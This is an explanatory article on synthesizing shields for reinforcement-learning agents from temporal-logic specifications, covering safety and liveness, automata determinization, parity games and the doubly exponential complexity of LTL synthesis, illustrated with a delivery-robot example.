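# The computational cost of synthesizing shields for omega-regular objectives

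## What has to be computed to build a shield that also guarantees progress?

A shield is a program that runs beside a learning agent and permits or replaces the agent's actions so that a formal specification holds. The agent is typically a reinforcement learner, which tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually settles on a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as it can. This process does not rule out disastrous actions, either during training or after it. To rule them out, a synthesis algorithm uses the specification and a finite model of the environment to compute, before the agent starts, which actions are acceptable in which situations. At run time the shield mostly looks up the result. Synthesis therefore takes most of the computation, and the amount depends heavily on the specification.

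Shields were first proposed for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small component to such a design to correct wrong outputs without delay. Their example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may depend on sensors, the time of day and the weather, but the critical rules are short: the lights are never green on both roads, both are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green passes from one road to the other only after a phase with both red. An automaton with three ordinary states and one error state captures these rules, however complicated the controller is. This was the approach's computational appeal, because the synthesis algorithm needs only a few critical rules, not the design. Bloem and colleagues required correctness, meaning that the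 controller and shield together obey the rules, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only when it has to and as little as possible.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to learning agents. The shield sits either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it checks the chosen action and substitutes a safe one if necessary. The paper also adds a model of the environment, which a shield needs to determine, for example, how early a car heading for a cliff must brake. Its worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at one to two litres a second while the valve is open, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds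 of inflow could add six litres while nothing flows out. This threshold came from solving a game with 602 states, not from the specification.

Both teams confined themselves to rules about what must never happen.

### The robot that stands still

A delivery robot shares a grid of 20 by 20 cells with one moving obstacle, a cart. In each turn the robot waits or moves to a neighbouring cell, and then the cart must move to a neighbouring cell. The cart never drives into the robot, so a collision happens only if the robot drives into the cart. The robot's battery has 50 levels, from 0 to 49. A move uses one level, waiting uses none, and arriving at a depot refills the battery. The two depots, A and B, are in opposite corners, 38 moves apart. The robot must never collide with the cart, must never reach battery level 0, and must visit both depots again and again.

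A shield that enforces only the rules about collisions and the battery doesn't guarantee deliveries, because a robot that waits forever obeys both. The shield would even let the agent run the battery down to level 1 in the middle of the grid. Waiting would then be the only action left that breaks no rule, so the robot could never make another delivery.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions behind this failure. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of runs. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. "The robot never collides" is a safety property because a collision happens at a definite step and nothing afterwards undoes it. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole run in P. "The robot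 visits depot A again and again" is a liveness property because the visits may still begin after any number of steps without one. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any specification can be split into these two parts, as the robot's can.

Their definition allows any sequence of states as the continuation, but the robot can only make the moves that the model allows. Suppose it has one level of charge left and the nearest depot is ten cells away. Some sequences of states still end with the robot at depot A, but it can't drive any of them. So a shield that guarantees progress has to exclude dead ends that the safety rules permit.

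Excluding dead ends may still not be enough. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built a shield that blocks exactly the actions that break a safety rule or make the recurring goals unattainable. They state that it keeps liveness achievable but does not enforce it. With such a shield, the robot always has enough charge to reach a depot but may still wait forever. How much this matters depends on the agent. The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent with an ε-greedy strategy, which picks a random action with some small probability and so eventually tries everything the shield permits. For such an agent, removing the dead ends can suffice. An agent with a fixed policy may never make progress by itself, so the shield has to force a move at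 some point. Any move it forces may be premature, because the agent might have set off by itself one step later.

Shields that enforce progress are recent and uncommon. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents one for already trained policies and describes earlier work of that kind as mainly about safety. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes a model and a safety property as input.

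### From a sentence to a formula

For an objective with both parts, the standard computation runs through a fixed chain:

formula → nondeterministic automaton → deterministic automaton → product game → winning region → shield

The formula belongs to linear temporal logic, or LTL, a language for properties of infinite runs. Its building blocks are propositions, statements that are true or false in a given state, such as "the robot is at depot A". The grammar is short:

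φ ::= true | false | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any proposition, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". X φ ("next") holds if φ holds one step later. For example, "X open" means that the valve is open at the next step. φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that. For example, "red U clear" means that the light stays red until the road is clear, and that the road does become clear. Two abbreviations are especially common in practice. F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always") stands for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ holds now and at every later step.

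Nesting the abbreviations gives the patterns that matter for progress. G F p means that at every step p still lies ahead or holds now, so p holds infinitely often. F G p means that from some point on p holds for ever. The robot's specification becomes

G ¬collision ∧ G ¬flat ∧ G F depotA ∧ G F depotB

The length of a formula, n, is the number of operators and propositions in it, counting repetitions. For the robot n is 15.

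### Automata that read infinite runs

A shield can execute an automaton step by step, which it cannot do with a formula. The automaton has finitely many states and changes state at each step according to which propositions are true. An omega-regular objective is a set of infinite runs that such an automaton can recognise, and every LTL formula describes one.

The usual first translation produces a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. Such an automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a run if some way of choosing among them visits an accepting state infinitely often. For the objective "from some point on, the robot stays in the left half of the grid", two states are enough. The automaton stays in its initial state and at some moment jumps to an accepting state, where it can remain only while the robot is in the left half. The jump is a guess that the robot will not leave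 the left half again. The automaton accepts the run if at least one possible guess is right, even if others are wrong.

A shield has to act before it can check a guess about the future, so the next step replaces the automaton with a deterministic parity automaton. This has exactly one run for each input, and each of its states has a number called its priority. It accepts if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, if the sequence of priorities contains 7 twice and then alternates between 3 and 6 forever, the automaton accepts because 6 is the highest priority that occurs infinitely often. For the left-half objective, two states are enough, one with priority 2 for "in the left half" and one with priority 3 for "elsewhere". If the robot is outside the left half only finitely often, then 2 is the only priority that occurs infinitely often, and the automaton accepts.

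*Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre et al., 2023), a textbook on infinite games, gives the classical theorem that nondeterministic Büchi automata and deterministic parity automata recognise the same objectives. Converting the first kind to the second, called determinization, therefore loses no objectives, but it can increase the number of states.

The robot's formula is simple enough to write its deterministic automaton down directly, with four states:

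- "Seek A", the initial state, has priority 1. The automaton stays there until the robot reaches depot A and then moves to "seek B".
- "Seek B" also has priority 1. The automaton stays there until the robot reaches depot B and then moves to "round complete".
- "Round complete" has priority 2. The next step leads back to "seek A", or straight to "seek B" should the robot already be at depot A.
- "Failed" has priority 1. A collision or a flat battery leads there from every other state, and no transition leads out.

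If the robot keeps completing rounds, priority 2 recurs forever and the automaton accepts. If it collides, runs out of charge or stops visiting one of the depots, only priority 1 recurs. Bertrand and colleagues use a slightly different convention, attaching priorities to transitions instead of states, which would make the "round complete" state unnecessary.

### The game and its winning region

The automaton accepts or rejects runs, and a separate environment model describes the grid, cart and battery. The model is a finite graph of states, agent actions and possible responses. In the robot's model, each state records the robot's cell, the cart's cell and the battery level. The product game combines the model with the automaton, so each position is a pair of a model state and an automaton state. The agent's side picks an action, the environment picks one of the responses that the model allows,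 and the automaton makes its one possible move. The result is a parity game, in which each position has the priority of its automaton state and the agent's side wins an infinite play if the highest priority seen infinitely often is even.

The winning region is the set of positions from which the agent's side can guarantee a win, whatever the environment does. It can exclude positions where nothing has gone wrong yet. In the drone example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the drone can fly north or east from one cell, but the wind can push it into a building either way, so that cell is outside the winning region. For a pure safety objective, the algorithm works backwards from the set of crash positions. It repeatedly adds every position from which the environment can force a step into the set, and stops when there are no more to add. The positions outside the set form the winning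 region. One backward pass is not enough for objectives with liveness, because waiting forever can violate them without reaching any bad position from which the algorithm could start.

One can find the robot's winning region by hand. Leaving aside positions in which it has already failed, the robot can win exactly when its charge is at least its distance to the nearest depot. With less charge, it runs out on the way. Otherwise, it can follow a shortest path, waiting one turn whenever the cart occupies the next cell. The cart cannot stand still, so it leaves the cell and the robot moves in. Once recharged, the robot has 49 levels of charge for a trip of at most 38 moves to the other depot, so it can keep travelling between the depots forever. The winning region for the safety rules alone is larger, because it contains every position with at least one level of charge, including all those with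 too little to reach a depot.

The product checks the objective and also supplies memory, in the form of the automaton state. The robot needs this memory because what it should do in a cell depends on which depot comes next, and the cell does not contain that information. Bertrand and colleagues illustrate this with a game that has one position and two loops, both of which the player must use infinitely often. A strategy that looks only at the current position always takes the same loop and loses, but one bit of memory is enough to win. In a parity game, the winner never needs to remember more than the current position, so a finished shield can work from a table indexed by the positions of the product game.

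How to fill in that table depends on the objective. For safety, the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues permits exactly the actions that lead to a position in the winning region whatever the environment does next. For progress, the shield must also be able to bring about the next depot visit, which requires a winning strategy, or a description of many winning strategies at once to leave the agent some freedom.

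Five quantities determine the cost of the whole chain.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the robot example |
|---|---|---|
| n | length of the formula | 15 |
| S | number of states in the environment model | one for each combination of robot cell, cart cell and battery level |
| A | number of states in the deterministic automaton | 4 |
| N | number of positions in the product game | at most S × A |
| d | number of different priorities | 2 |

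Some constructions insert an extra position between the agent's action and the environment's response, which makes N somewhat larger than S × A. The robot example is easy because its automaton is tiny. In the worst case, synthesis from an LTL formula takes time doubly exponential in n, growing like 2^(2^n).

### Why the environment is an adversary

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to its possible outcomes with fixed probabilities. Removing the probabilities and letting an opponent choose among the outcomes turns this model into a two-player game, although a real cart does not deliberately work against the robot.

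For safety rules, assuming an adversarial environment makes the shield no stricter than necessary if the guarantee must be absolute. A collision takes finitely many steps, so if the model allows a sequence of responses that leads to one, that sequence has positive probability, and a shield that ignores it will fail in some fraction of runs. Alshiekh and colleagues disable an action for this reason, even though the water level might stay where it is and cause no harm. Assuming an adversary is also practical because the data to estimate the probabilities may not exist.

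For progress, it does matter whether the cart is treated as an opponent or as moving at random. If the rules also let the cart stand still, an opponent can park it on depot A forever, and no strategy of the robot satisfies the specification. A cart that moves at random, driving off with probability one half in each turn, will eventually leave the depot with probability one, so the robot only has to wait. Anand and colleagues therefore offer two guarantees. Sure winning means that every possible run satisfies the objective, and for it they treat the randomness as an opponent. Almost-sure winning means that the objective holds with probability one, and for it they keep the randomness as a third kind of player that moves by chance.

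For either guarantee, the synthesis algorithm needs only the graph of possible transitions, not their probabilities. Sure winning ignores the probabilities because the opponent may choose any outcome. For almost-sure winning, the exact values don't matter because the model is finite and every possible outcome has a fixed positive probability. If the robot takes the same action in the same position infinitely often, then with probability one each possible outcome of that action occurs infinitely often. For example, if the cart's chance of driving off is reduced from one half to one in a thousand, the robot waits much longer on average, but the cart still leaves with probability one.

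Enforcing a limit on risk, however, requires knowing probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in an environment where the agent may slip into lava. The algorithm has to know how likely a slip is to determine which actions stay below the threshold.

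## Why does synthesis from a temporal-logic formula take doubly exponential time?

The input to the classical synthesis problem is an LTL formula, with no separate model of the environment. The formula's propositions fall into two groups, and at every step the environment sets those in one group and the controller sets those in the other. The controller knows everything that has happened so far but nothing about what comes next. The task is to decide whether the controller has a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the environment does, and to compute one if it exists. Shield synthesis fits this format because one can write the rules for the grid, the cart and the battery into the formula as assumptions about the environment.

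Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, gave an algorithm for LTL synthesis that takes doubly exponential time. No fundamentally faster algorithm exists, because the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(2^p(n)), where n is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. Completeness means that LTL synthesis is in this class and that every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. Khalimov (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, credits both the algorithm and the completeness result to the 1989 paper, while Vardi, in *The Siren Song of Temporal Synthesis*, credits completeness to Rosner's work a year later.

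Two related problems are much cheaper. In satisfiability, the question is whether any run at all makes the formula true. In model checking, it is whether every run of a given finite system does. Both are PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve them with polynomial memory, and therefore in at most exponential time. A small formula from Arteche and Hermo (2021), in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments*, shows how synthesis differs:

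q ∧ G (X p ↔ q)

The environment sets p and the controller sets q. The formula is satisfiable, because it holds if both propositions are true at every step. But no controller can enforce it, because a controller must choose q without knowing what p will be later. It has to make q true at the first step, which requires p to be true at the second, and the environment can make p false.

### The upper bound, step by step

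The standard algorithm first translates the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. Each state of this automaton is a set of subformulas assumed to hold at the current step. A formula of length n has at most n subformulas, so there are at most 2^n such sets. To move to the next state, the automaton splits each subformula into a part about the present and a part about the next step. For example, F depotA holds now if the robot is at depot A now, or if F depotA holds at the next step. The automaton guesses which case applies, and in the second case it carries F depotA into its next state. The acceptance condition excludes runs that carry F depotA forward forever without the robot reaching depot A. Including the bookkeeping for this condition, the automaton has 2^O(n) states, where O(n) means at most a constant times n, and this accounts for the first of the two exponentials.

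This automaton is enough to check satisfiability. The algorithm searches for one accepting run, generating states as needed and keeping only a few in memory at a time. Each state is a list of at most n subformulas. Solving a game also requires determinizing the automaton, because the controller has to act before it can check a guess about the future.

Determinization keeps track of the set of states that the nondeterministic automaton could currently be in. An automaton with m states has 2^m such sets. Infinite runs also require some information about when each possible run last visited an accepting state, which Safra's 1988 construction supplies. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2005) uses bounds of 2^O(m log m) states and about m priorities for the resulting parity automaton. Since m is itself 2^O(n), m log m is also 2^O(n). Determinization therefore adds the second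 exponential, giving an automaton with A = 2^(2^O(n)) states but only d = 2^O(n) priorities.

The last step is to solve the parity game. Classical algorithms take time of about N^d for a game with N positions and d priorities. This looks like a third exponential, but it isn't one:

(2^(2^O(n)))^(2^O(n)) = 2^(2^O(n) × 2^O(n)) = 2^(2^O(n))

Multiplying two singly exponential numbers gives another singly exponential number, so the total stays doubly exponential. If there is a separate environment model with S states, N is at most S × A. For a fixed formula, A and d are constants, so the running time is polynomial in S. The running time grows doubly exponentially only in the length of the formula.

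### A short formula with a huge deterministic automaton

Kupferman and Vardi prove that the second exponential is unavoidable for deterministic automata, using a property that goes back to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981). A run consists of the letters 0, 1, # and $, one at each step. Words of k bits appear between # signs, then comes a single $, then one more word of k bits, and then # forever. The property is that the word after the $ also occurred earlier between two # signs. For k = 3, the run

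# 010 # 111 # 100 # $ 111 # # # …

has the property. With 011 after the $, it would not.

Two formulas joined by ∧ express this, along with a simple rule that exactly one letter is true at each step. The first fixes the format, with b standing for 0 ∨ 1 and occurring k times:

(¬$) U ($ ∧ X(b ∧ X(b ∧ … X(b ∧ X G #) … )))

The second finds the earlier occurrence. X^i stands for i "next" operators in a row:

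F (# ∧ X^(k+1) # ∧ C_1 ∧ … ∧ C_k), where C_i = (X^i 0 ∧ F($ ∧ X^i 0)) ∨ (X^i 1 ∧ F($ ∧ X^i 1))

C_i compares the i-th bit after the # with the i-th bit after the $. Each C_i contains four chains of i "next" operators, so C_1 through C_k contain 2k(k+1) "next" operators in total, and the length of the formula grows like k².

A nondeterministic automaton can recognise the property by guessing at some # that the next word is the right one. It stores that word's k bits, ignores everything else until the $, and then compares. This takes 5 × 2^k − 1 states: one for waiting, 2^(k+1) − 1 for reading the word, 2^k for holding it until the $, and 2^(k+1) − 1 for comparing it bit by bit.

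A deterministic automaton must record which words it has read, because any of them could matter later. To prove this, take any set M of k-bit words and write its members one after another between # signs. Suppose that the automaton is in the same state after the list for M as after the list for a different set M′. Some word w belongs to exactly one of the two sets. Continue both lists with $, then w, then # forever. Because the automaton is deterministic and continues from the same state, it accepts both inputs or rejects both, but exactly one of them has the property. Every set therefore needs its own state. There are 2^k words and hence 2^(2^k) sets, so the automaton needs at least 2^(2^k) states. The argument doesn't use the acceptance condition, so it holds for parity automata and every other deterministic kind.

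| k | States of the guessing automaton | States of any deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | at least 256 |
| 5 | 159 | at least 4,294,967,296 |
| 8 | 1,279 | at least 1.1 × 10^77 |

Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) measured the actual automaton sizes for this family with Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata. The smallest deterministic automata had 15, 106 and 3,057 states for k = 1, 2 and 3, against proved lower bounds of 4, 16 and 256. The third took 11.7 seconds to compute, and the program ran out of memory at k = 4.

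The formula's length n grows like k², so the example gives a lower bound of only 2^(2^√n), up to a constant factor in front of the root. In *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*, Kupferman and Rosenberg (2010) closed this gap by raising the lower bound to 2^(2^Ω(n)), where Ω(n) stands for at least a constant times n. One of their formulas uses a separate pair of propositions for each bit position, so comparing the fifth bits needs no chain of five "next" operators, and the formula's length grows only linearly with k.

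A small change to the example gives a lower bound on the number of memory states a controller needs. Suppose the environment writes the letters, first a list of registered door codes and then the code a visitor enters. One step later, the controller must open the door if and only if the visitor's code is on the list. By the same argument, any correct controller has a different memory state for each of the 2^(2^k) possible lists, however it is computed. A program can store the list as a table of 2^k bits, which is 32 bits for k = 5. But a synthesis algorithm that goes through the automaton's states one by one must visit 4.3 billion of them.

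### Why no algorithm avoids the cost

The hardness proof encodes an arbitrary doubly exponential-time computation in a synthesis problem, which shows that every synthesis algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The size of the deterministic automaton doesn't prove this, because an algorithm might decide whether a controller exists without building the automaton, just as the satisfiability algorithm avoids building it.

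The proof that synthesis needs doubly exponential time starts from alternating Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a control unit that moves along a tape and rewrites one cell at a time. In an alternating machine, a player who wants the machine to accept chooses the moves in some states, and an opponent chooses them in the others. The machine accepts its input if the first player can force acceptance. A tape of 2^k cells has doubly exponentially many possible contents, and finding the winner means solving a game on all of them. Alternating machines with exponential space solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME.

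Given such a machine and an input, the proof constructs a formula of polynomial length that a controller can enforce if and only if the machine accepts. To enforce it, the controller has to write out an accepting computation. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) uses this kind of encoding in a related proof, where a configuration (a snapshot of the machine) is a sequence of exponentially many cells and a run is a sequence of configurations. The controller picks the first player's moves, and the environment picks the opponent's.

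The difficult part is making the controller copy the tape correctly from one configuration to the next. A cell and its successor in the next configuration are exponentially far apart, too far to link with a chain of "next" operators. Each cell therefore carries its address as a k-bit number, and the environment may flag any cell that the controller has just written. The formula then requires the flagged cell's content to follow from the cell with the same address in the previous configuration and that cell's two neighbours. Matching the addresses takes k comparisons of single bits, like matching the word after the $.

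A controller that writes the computation correctly passes every check the environment can make, while one that writes an incorrect cell fails if the environment checks that cell. The environment must choose which cell to check after the controller has written it, because otherwise the controller could write that cell correctly and make errors elsewhere. The construction also depends on the environment acting as an opponent. In satisfiability, a single satisfying word would determine both the computation and the checks, so it could contain incorrect cells that are never checked.

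The resulting lower bound is unconditional, whereas the hardness of NP-complete problems depends on the unproved hypothesis that P ≠ NP. The bound follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which states that algorithms with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. The theorem implies that 2EXPTIME contains a problem that no algorithm solves in time 2^p(n) for any polynomial p. That problem translates into LTL synthesis in polynomial time, so a singly exponential algorithm for LTL synthesis would also solve it in singly exponential time, which is impossible.

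### Liveness is not the source of the second exponential

Shields with progress guarantees need more machinery than safety shields, but the doubly exponential cost can arise without a liveness requirement that something happen again and again. The repeated-word property has no such requirement. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz class it as an obligation property, meaning one that can be built from safety properties with "and", "or" and "not".

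The lower bound also holds without liveness. The opposite rule requires the word after the $ to be new, but doesn't require a $ to appear. Any violation is visible k steps after the $, so this is a safety property. It can be written using only the temporal operators "always" and "next". The formula requires that there is at most one $ and that, at every # that opens a k-bit word, some bit of that word differs from the corresponding bit after any later $. The argument with the sets M and M′ applies unchanged, so a deterministic automaton again needs at least 2^(2^k) states.

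Synthesis can also take doubly exponential time when runs are finite. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, studied LTL on runs that end, where "eventually" means "before the end". Their algorithm translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton on finite words, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, and then makes it deterministic by tracking sets of states, which can add a second exponential. One backward pass then solves the game, as for safety objectives, except that it starts from the automaton's final states and finds the states from which the controller can force the run to reach them. This pass takes time linear in the number of states, so both exponentials come from constructing the automata. De Giacomo and Vardi prove that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, and their lower bound again uses alternating machines with exponential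 space. Baier, Camacho and colleagues (2016), in *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete*, argued for a single exponential, but later work has kept the doubly exponential bound.

The result also holds for safety objectives, because the environment has one in the same game. The controller wins by ending the run when the formula holds, and the environment wins by preventing this forever. One of the two always has a winning strategy, so deciding whether the environment can win is exactly as hard as deciding whether the controller can.

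The complexity of synthesis is less clear for Safety LTL, a fragment of LTL whose formulas use "not" only directly in front of propositions. They can use "next" and "release" (a generalisation of "always") but not "until". Every safety property that LTL can express has a formula in this fragment, though possibly a much longer one. The known algorithms take doubly exponential time, but the best proved lower bound is only singly exponential. In 2021, Arteche and Hermo claimed that one exponential is enough, and a later paper claimed that two are necessary. *Towards the exact complexity of realizability for Safety LTL* (Arteche and Hermo, 2024) reports that both proofs were wrong and leaves the exact complexity open. The new-word rule does force a doubly exponential automaton in this fragment, but nobody has shown that every synthesis algorithm for the fragment must take doubly exponential time.

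### Chance instead of an opponent

Treating the environment as random does not lower the worst-case complexity either. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, determined the complexity of checking probabilistic programs, including concurrent ones, against their specifications. Concurrent probabilistic programs correspond to Markov decision processes, and deciding whether some policy in such a process satisfies an LTL formula with probability one is 2EXPTIME-complete. *Two Variable vs. Linear Temporal Logic in Model Checking and Games* (2013) proves the same even for a logic whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and its counterpart for the past.

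The hardness proof for games suggests why, because random draws can replace the opponent when the requirement must hold with probability one. The draws choose the opponent's moves and the objections, and a step counter ensures that the machine always halts. If the machine doesn't accept, then for every policy of the controller, some finite sequence of draws leads to rejection or exposes a false cell. That sequence has positive probability, so the controller succeeds with probability less than one. If the machine does accept, a controller that reports every cell correctly and chooses the right moves succeeds whatever the draws are.

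### What the bound means for a particular formula

A worst-case bound describes the hardest formulas of each length, and a given formula may fall far below it. The robot's formula has length 15, and 2^(2^15) has 9,865 digits, but four states are enough for the formula's deterministic automaton because nothing in the formula refers back to a large collection of earlier events.

Many practical rules can also be checked using only recent history. Checking the water tank's rule about the valve, for example, requires only the last few settings. Arteche and Hermo's 2021 paper covers formulas of this type, in which a single "always" precedes a condition whose only temporal operator is "next". The number of possible recent histories is then at most exponential in the length of the formula, and synthesis takes singly exponential time.

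But synthesis from a short formula can still take a lot of computation. For k = 5, the repeated-word formula has roughly 200 operators and propositions, yet its deterministic automaton has more than four billion states. The formula's length matters less than how far back the controller must remember and how many different pasts it must distinguish.

LTL synthesis has the same worst-case complexity on finite and infinite runs, but the synthesis researcher Shufang Zhu describes the available algorithms for infinite runs as much more difficult in practice. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) attributes the advantage of finite runs to determinization algorithms that perform well in practice, and reports that these algorithms have led to tools with unprecedented scalability in reactive synthesis. Liveness can therefore make synthesis slower in practice even though it doesn't cause the second exponential.

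Khalimov thinks engineers use synthesis less than model checking mostly because complete specifications are hard to write, and he doubts that computational complexity is the main obstacle. A shield's formula can be short, but then most of the detail has to go into the environment model.

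## What does it cost to make the automaton deterministic, and can the step be avoided?

A game cannot simply use the nondeterministic automaton, even though it can be exponentially smaller, because the right guess may depend on moves that nobody has made yet. The left-half objective shows this if it applies to the cart instead of the robot. If b stands for a step at which the cart is in the left half of the grid and a for any other step, the objective is "from some point on, only b", and the two-state nondeterministic automaton works as before. Its initial state is w (waiting) and its accepting state is c (committed). The automaton can stay in w on either letter or move to c on a b, after which an a ends the run.

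Suppose that the cart starts in the left half and may leave it for a single step, at any time or never. In the product game, someone has to choose between w and c, and the natural choice is the agent's side. If it moves to c before the cart has left, the cart can then leave, which ends the run. If it stays in w until the cart has left and returned, the cart can stay in the left half forever, and the automaton never reaches c. So the agent's side loses the product game, even though every possible play satisfies the objective.

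This error is one-sided. If the agent's side wins the product game, every play has an accepting run, so the objective holds. If it loses, it may still be able to win the original game. A shield built this way would therefore keep its guarantee but might forbid actions needlessly, and in the cart example there would be no shield at all. *A Tight Lower Bound for Determinization of Transition Labeled Büchi Automata* (Colcombet and Zdanowski, 2009) points out that the product game has the same winner as the original game when the automaton is deterministic, because such an automaton leaves no choices to guess.

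### Why tracking sets of states fails

For finite runs, it is enough to track the set of states the nondeterministic automaton could be in. For the automaton above, this gives two sets, {w} after every a and {w, c} after every b.

A rule that accepts when the set contains an accepting state infinitely often can accept inputs that should fail. For example, abababab… should fail because it contains infinitely many a's, but the set is {w, c} after every b, so the rule accepts it. The accepting state c keeps reappearing in the set only because new runs keep moving there, and each of them ends at the next a.

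No deterministic automaton with Büchi acceptance can recognise this objective. If one did, reading b's would eventually take it to an accepting state, because b forever satisfies the objective. After an a, reading more b's would take it to an accepting state again, for the same reason. Repeating this produces an input with infinitely many a's, which the automaton accepts even though it violates the objective.

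A parity condition works here, with priority 3 for {w} and priority 2 for {w, c}. In general, however, the sets don't contain enough information for any acceptance condition. If b leads from c to w instead of back to c, the automaton accepts exactly the inputs that contain bb infinitely often, because a run enters c on a b and can continue only if the next letter is also b. On the input bbabbabba…, the original and changed automata go through the same sequence of sets, but only the changed one accepts. A deterministic automaton therefore has to record something about how the runs reached their current states.

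### Safra's trees

Safra's 1988 construction remembers it in a tree. Each node of the tree contains a set of states, and the root contains all the states that the nondeterministic automaton could be in. A node's children contain those of its states that some run has reached by way of an accepting state since the construction created or last marked the node. In the account of Piterman (2007), in *From Nondeterministic Büchi and Streett Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, the tree changes as follows with each letter:

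1. Replace the set in every node by the set of possible next states.
2. Give each node that now contains accepting states a new youngest child with exactly those states.
3. If two siblings share a state, remove it from the younger sibling and all its descendants.
4. Delete the nodes that are now empty.
5. If a node's children together contain all its states, delete all its descendants and mark the node.

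Two further steps manage the nodes' names. The new automaton accepts if some node stays in the tree from some point on and is marked infinitely often.

For the objective "from some point on, only b", the initial tree is a root labeled {w}, and the letter a leaves it unchanged. The first b changes the root's label to {w, c} and adds a child labeled {c}.

On a second b, step 1 leaves both sets unchanged. Step 2 gives the root a second child with {c} and gives the first child its own child with {c}. Step 3 removes c from the root's second child, and step 4 deletes that child because it is empty. In step 5, the first child and its own child contain the same states, so the construction deletes the grandchild and marks the first child. The tree is now the same as after the first b, except for the mark.

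If an a follows, the child becomes empty and the construction removes it. On abababab…, the child is therefore repeatedly created and removed without ever getting a mark, so the automaton rejects. On abbbb…, the child stays and gets a mark at every b from the second on, so the automaton accepts. The construction produces three trees in all.

The changed automaton shows what the trees add to the sets. After the first b, its tree is the same as the original's, with {w, c} in the root and {c} in the child. At the second b, the state in the child moves to w, and the root gets a new child with {c}. The two children now contain w and c, all the root's states, so the construction deletes both children and marks the root. On bbabbabba…, the root gets a mark in every round and never disappears, so the input is accepted. With the original automaton, the child gets a mark in every round but also disappears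 in every round, so the input is rejected.

When a node is marked, every state in it ends a run segment that started from a state in the node at the previous mark and has since visited an accepting state. If the node is marked infinitely often, these segments form infinitely many layers. An infinite tree with finite branching has an infinite path (König's lemma), so a single run passes through all the layers and visits accepting states infinitely often.

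### How many trees there are

Every node contains at least one state that none of its children contains, and siblings share no states. An automaton with m states therefore gives trees with at most m nodes. In Piterman's account, Safra's bound is the product of four numbers: at most 4^m tree shapes, m^m ways to name the nodes, m^m ways to place the states, and 3^m ways to record which nodes have received a mark or are missing. The product is 12^m × m^(2m), which is 2^O(m log m).

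The result is a deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs of state sets, and the automaton accepts if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. A parity automaton is preferable because Rabin games are harder to solve than parity games, but converting Safra's automaton with the standard gadget would multiply its number of states by another m² × m!.

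Piterman gets a parity automaton directly by renumbering the nodes. The root is always number 1, and older nodes have smaller numbers. When a node disappears, the numbers of all later nodes decrease to fill the gap. A surviving node's number can only fall, so it eventually stays constant. At each step, the automaton only has to record the smallest number whose node received a mark or disappeared. A mark gives an even priority and a deletion an odd one, and smaller numbers take precedence. In Piterman's convention, the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often determines acceptance, but subtracting every priority from 2m gives an equivalent automaton in which the highest does.

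With this numbering, there are at most (m − 1)! tree shapes, m^m ways to place the states, and 2m possible records of the last event. The automaton therefore has at most 2 × m^m × m! states, with 2m priorities. For m = 5, the bound is 2 × 3,125 × 120 = 750,000 states, with 10 priorities. For m = 10, it is 2 × 10^10 × 3,628,800, or about 7.3 × 10^16 states, with 20 priorities.

*Tighter Bounds for the Determinisation of Büchi Automata* (Schewe, 2009) removes the node names. This leaves structures called history trees, of which there are fewer than (1.65m)^m for large m. They suffice for a deterministic Rabin automaton whose acceptance condition refers to transitions instead of states, but the number of Rabin pairs becomes exponential in m. Schewe's parity version has O((m!)²) states and 2m priorities.

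Colcombet and Zdanowski proved that, in the worst case, no construction of deterministic Rabin automata can use even one state fewer than Schewe's history-tree construction. Their proof relies on the fact that a player can use the states of a deterministic Rabin automaton as memory. If a player can win some game with a given objective only by distinguishing s different pasts, every deterministic Rabin automaton for that objective needs at least s states. They constructed a game in which the winner has to distinguish all the history trees with the same root, and the general bound follows from this. Parity conditions are a special case of Rabin conditions, so the lower bound also applies to deterministic parity automata.

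Schewe's formula for counting history trees gives the last column below.

| States of the nondeterministic automaton | Safra's bound | Piterman's bound | History trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,304 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 750,000 | 4,471 |
| 10 | 6.2 × 10^30 | 7.3 × 10^16 | 7.6 × 10^10 |

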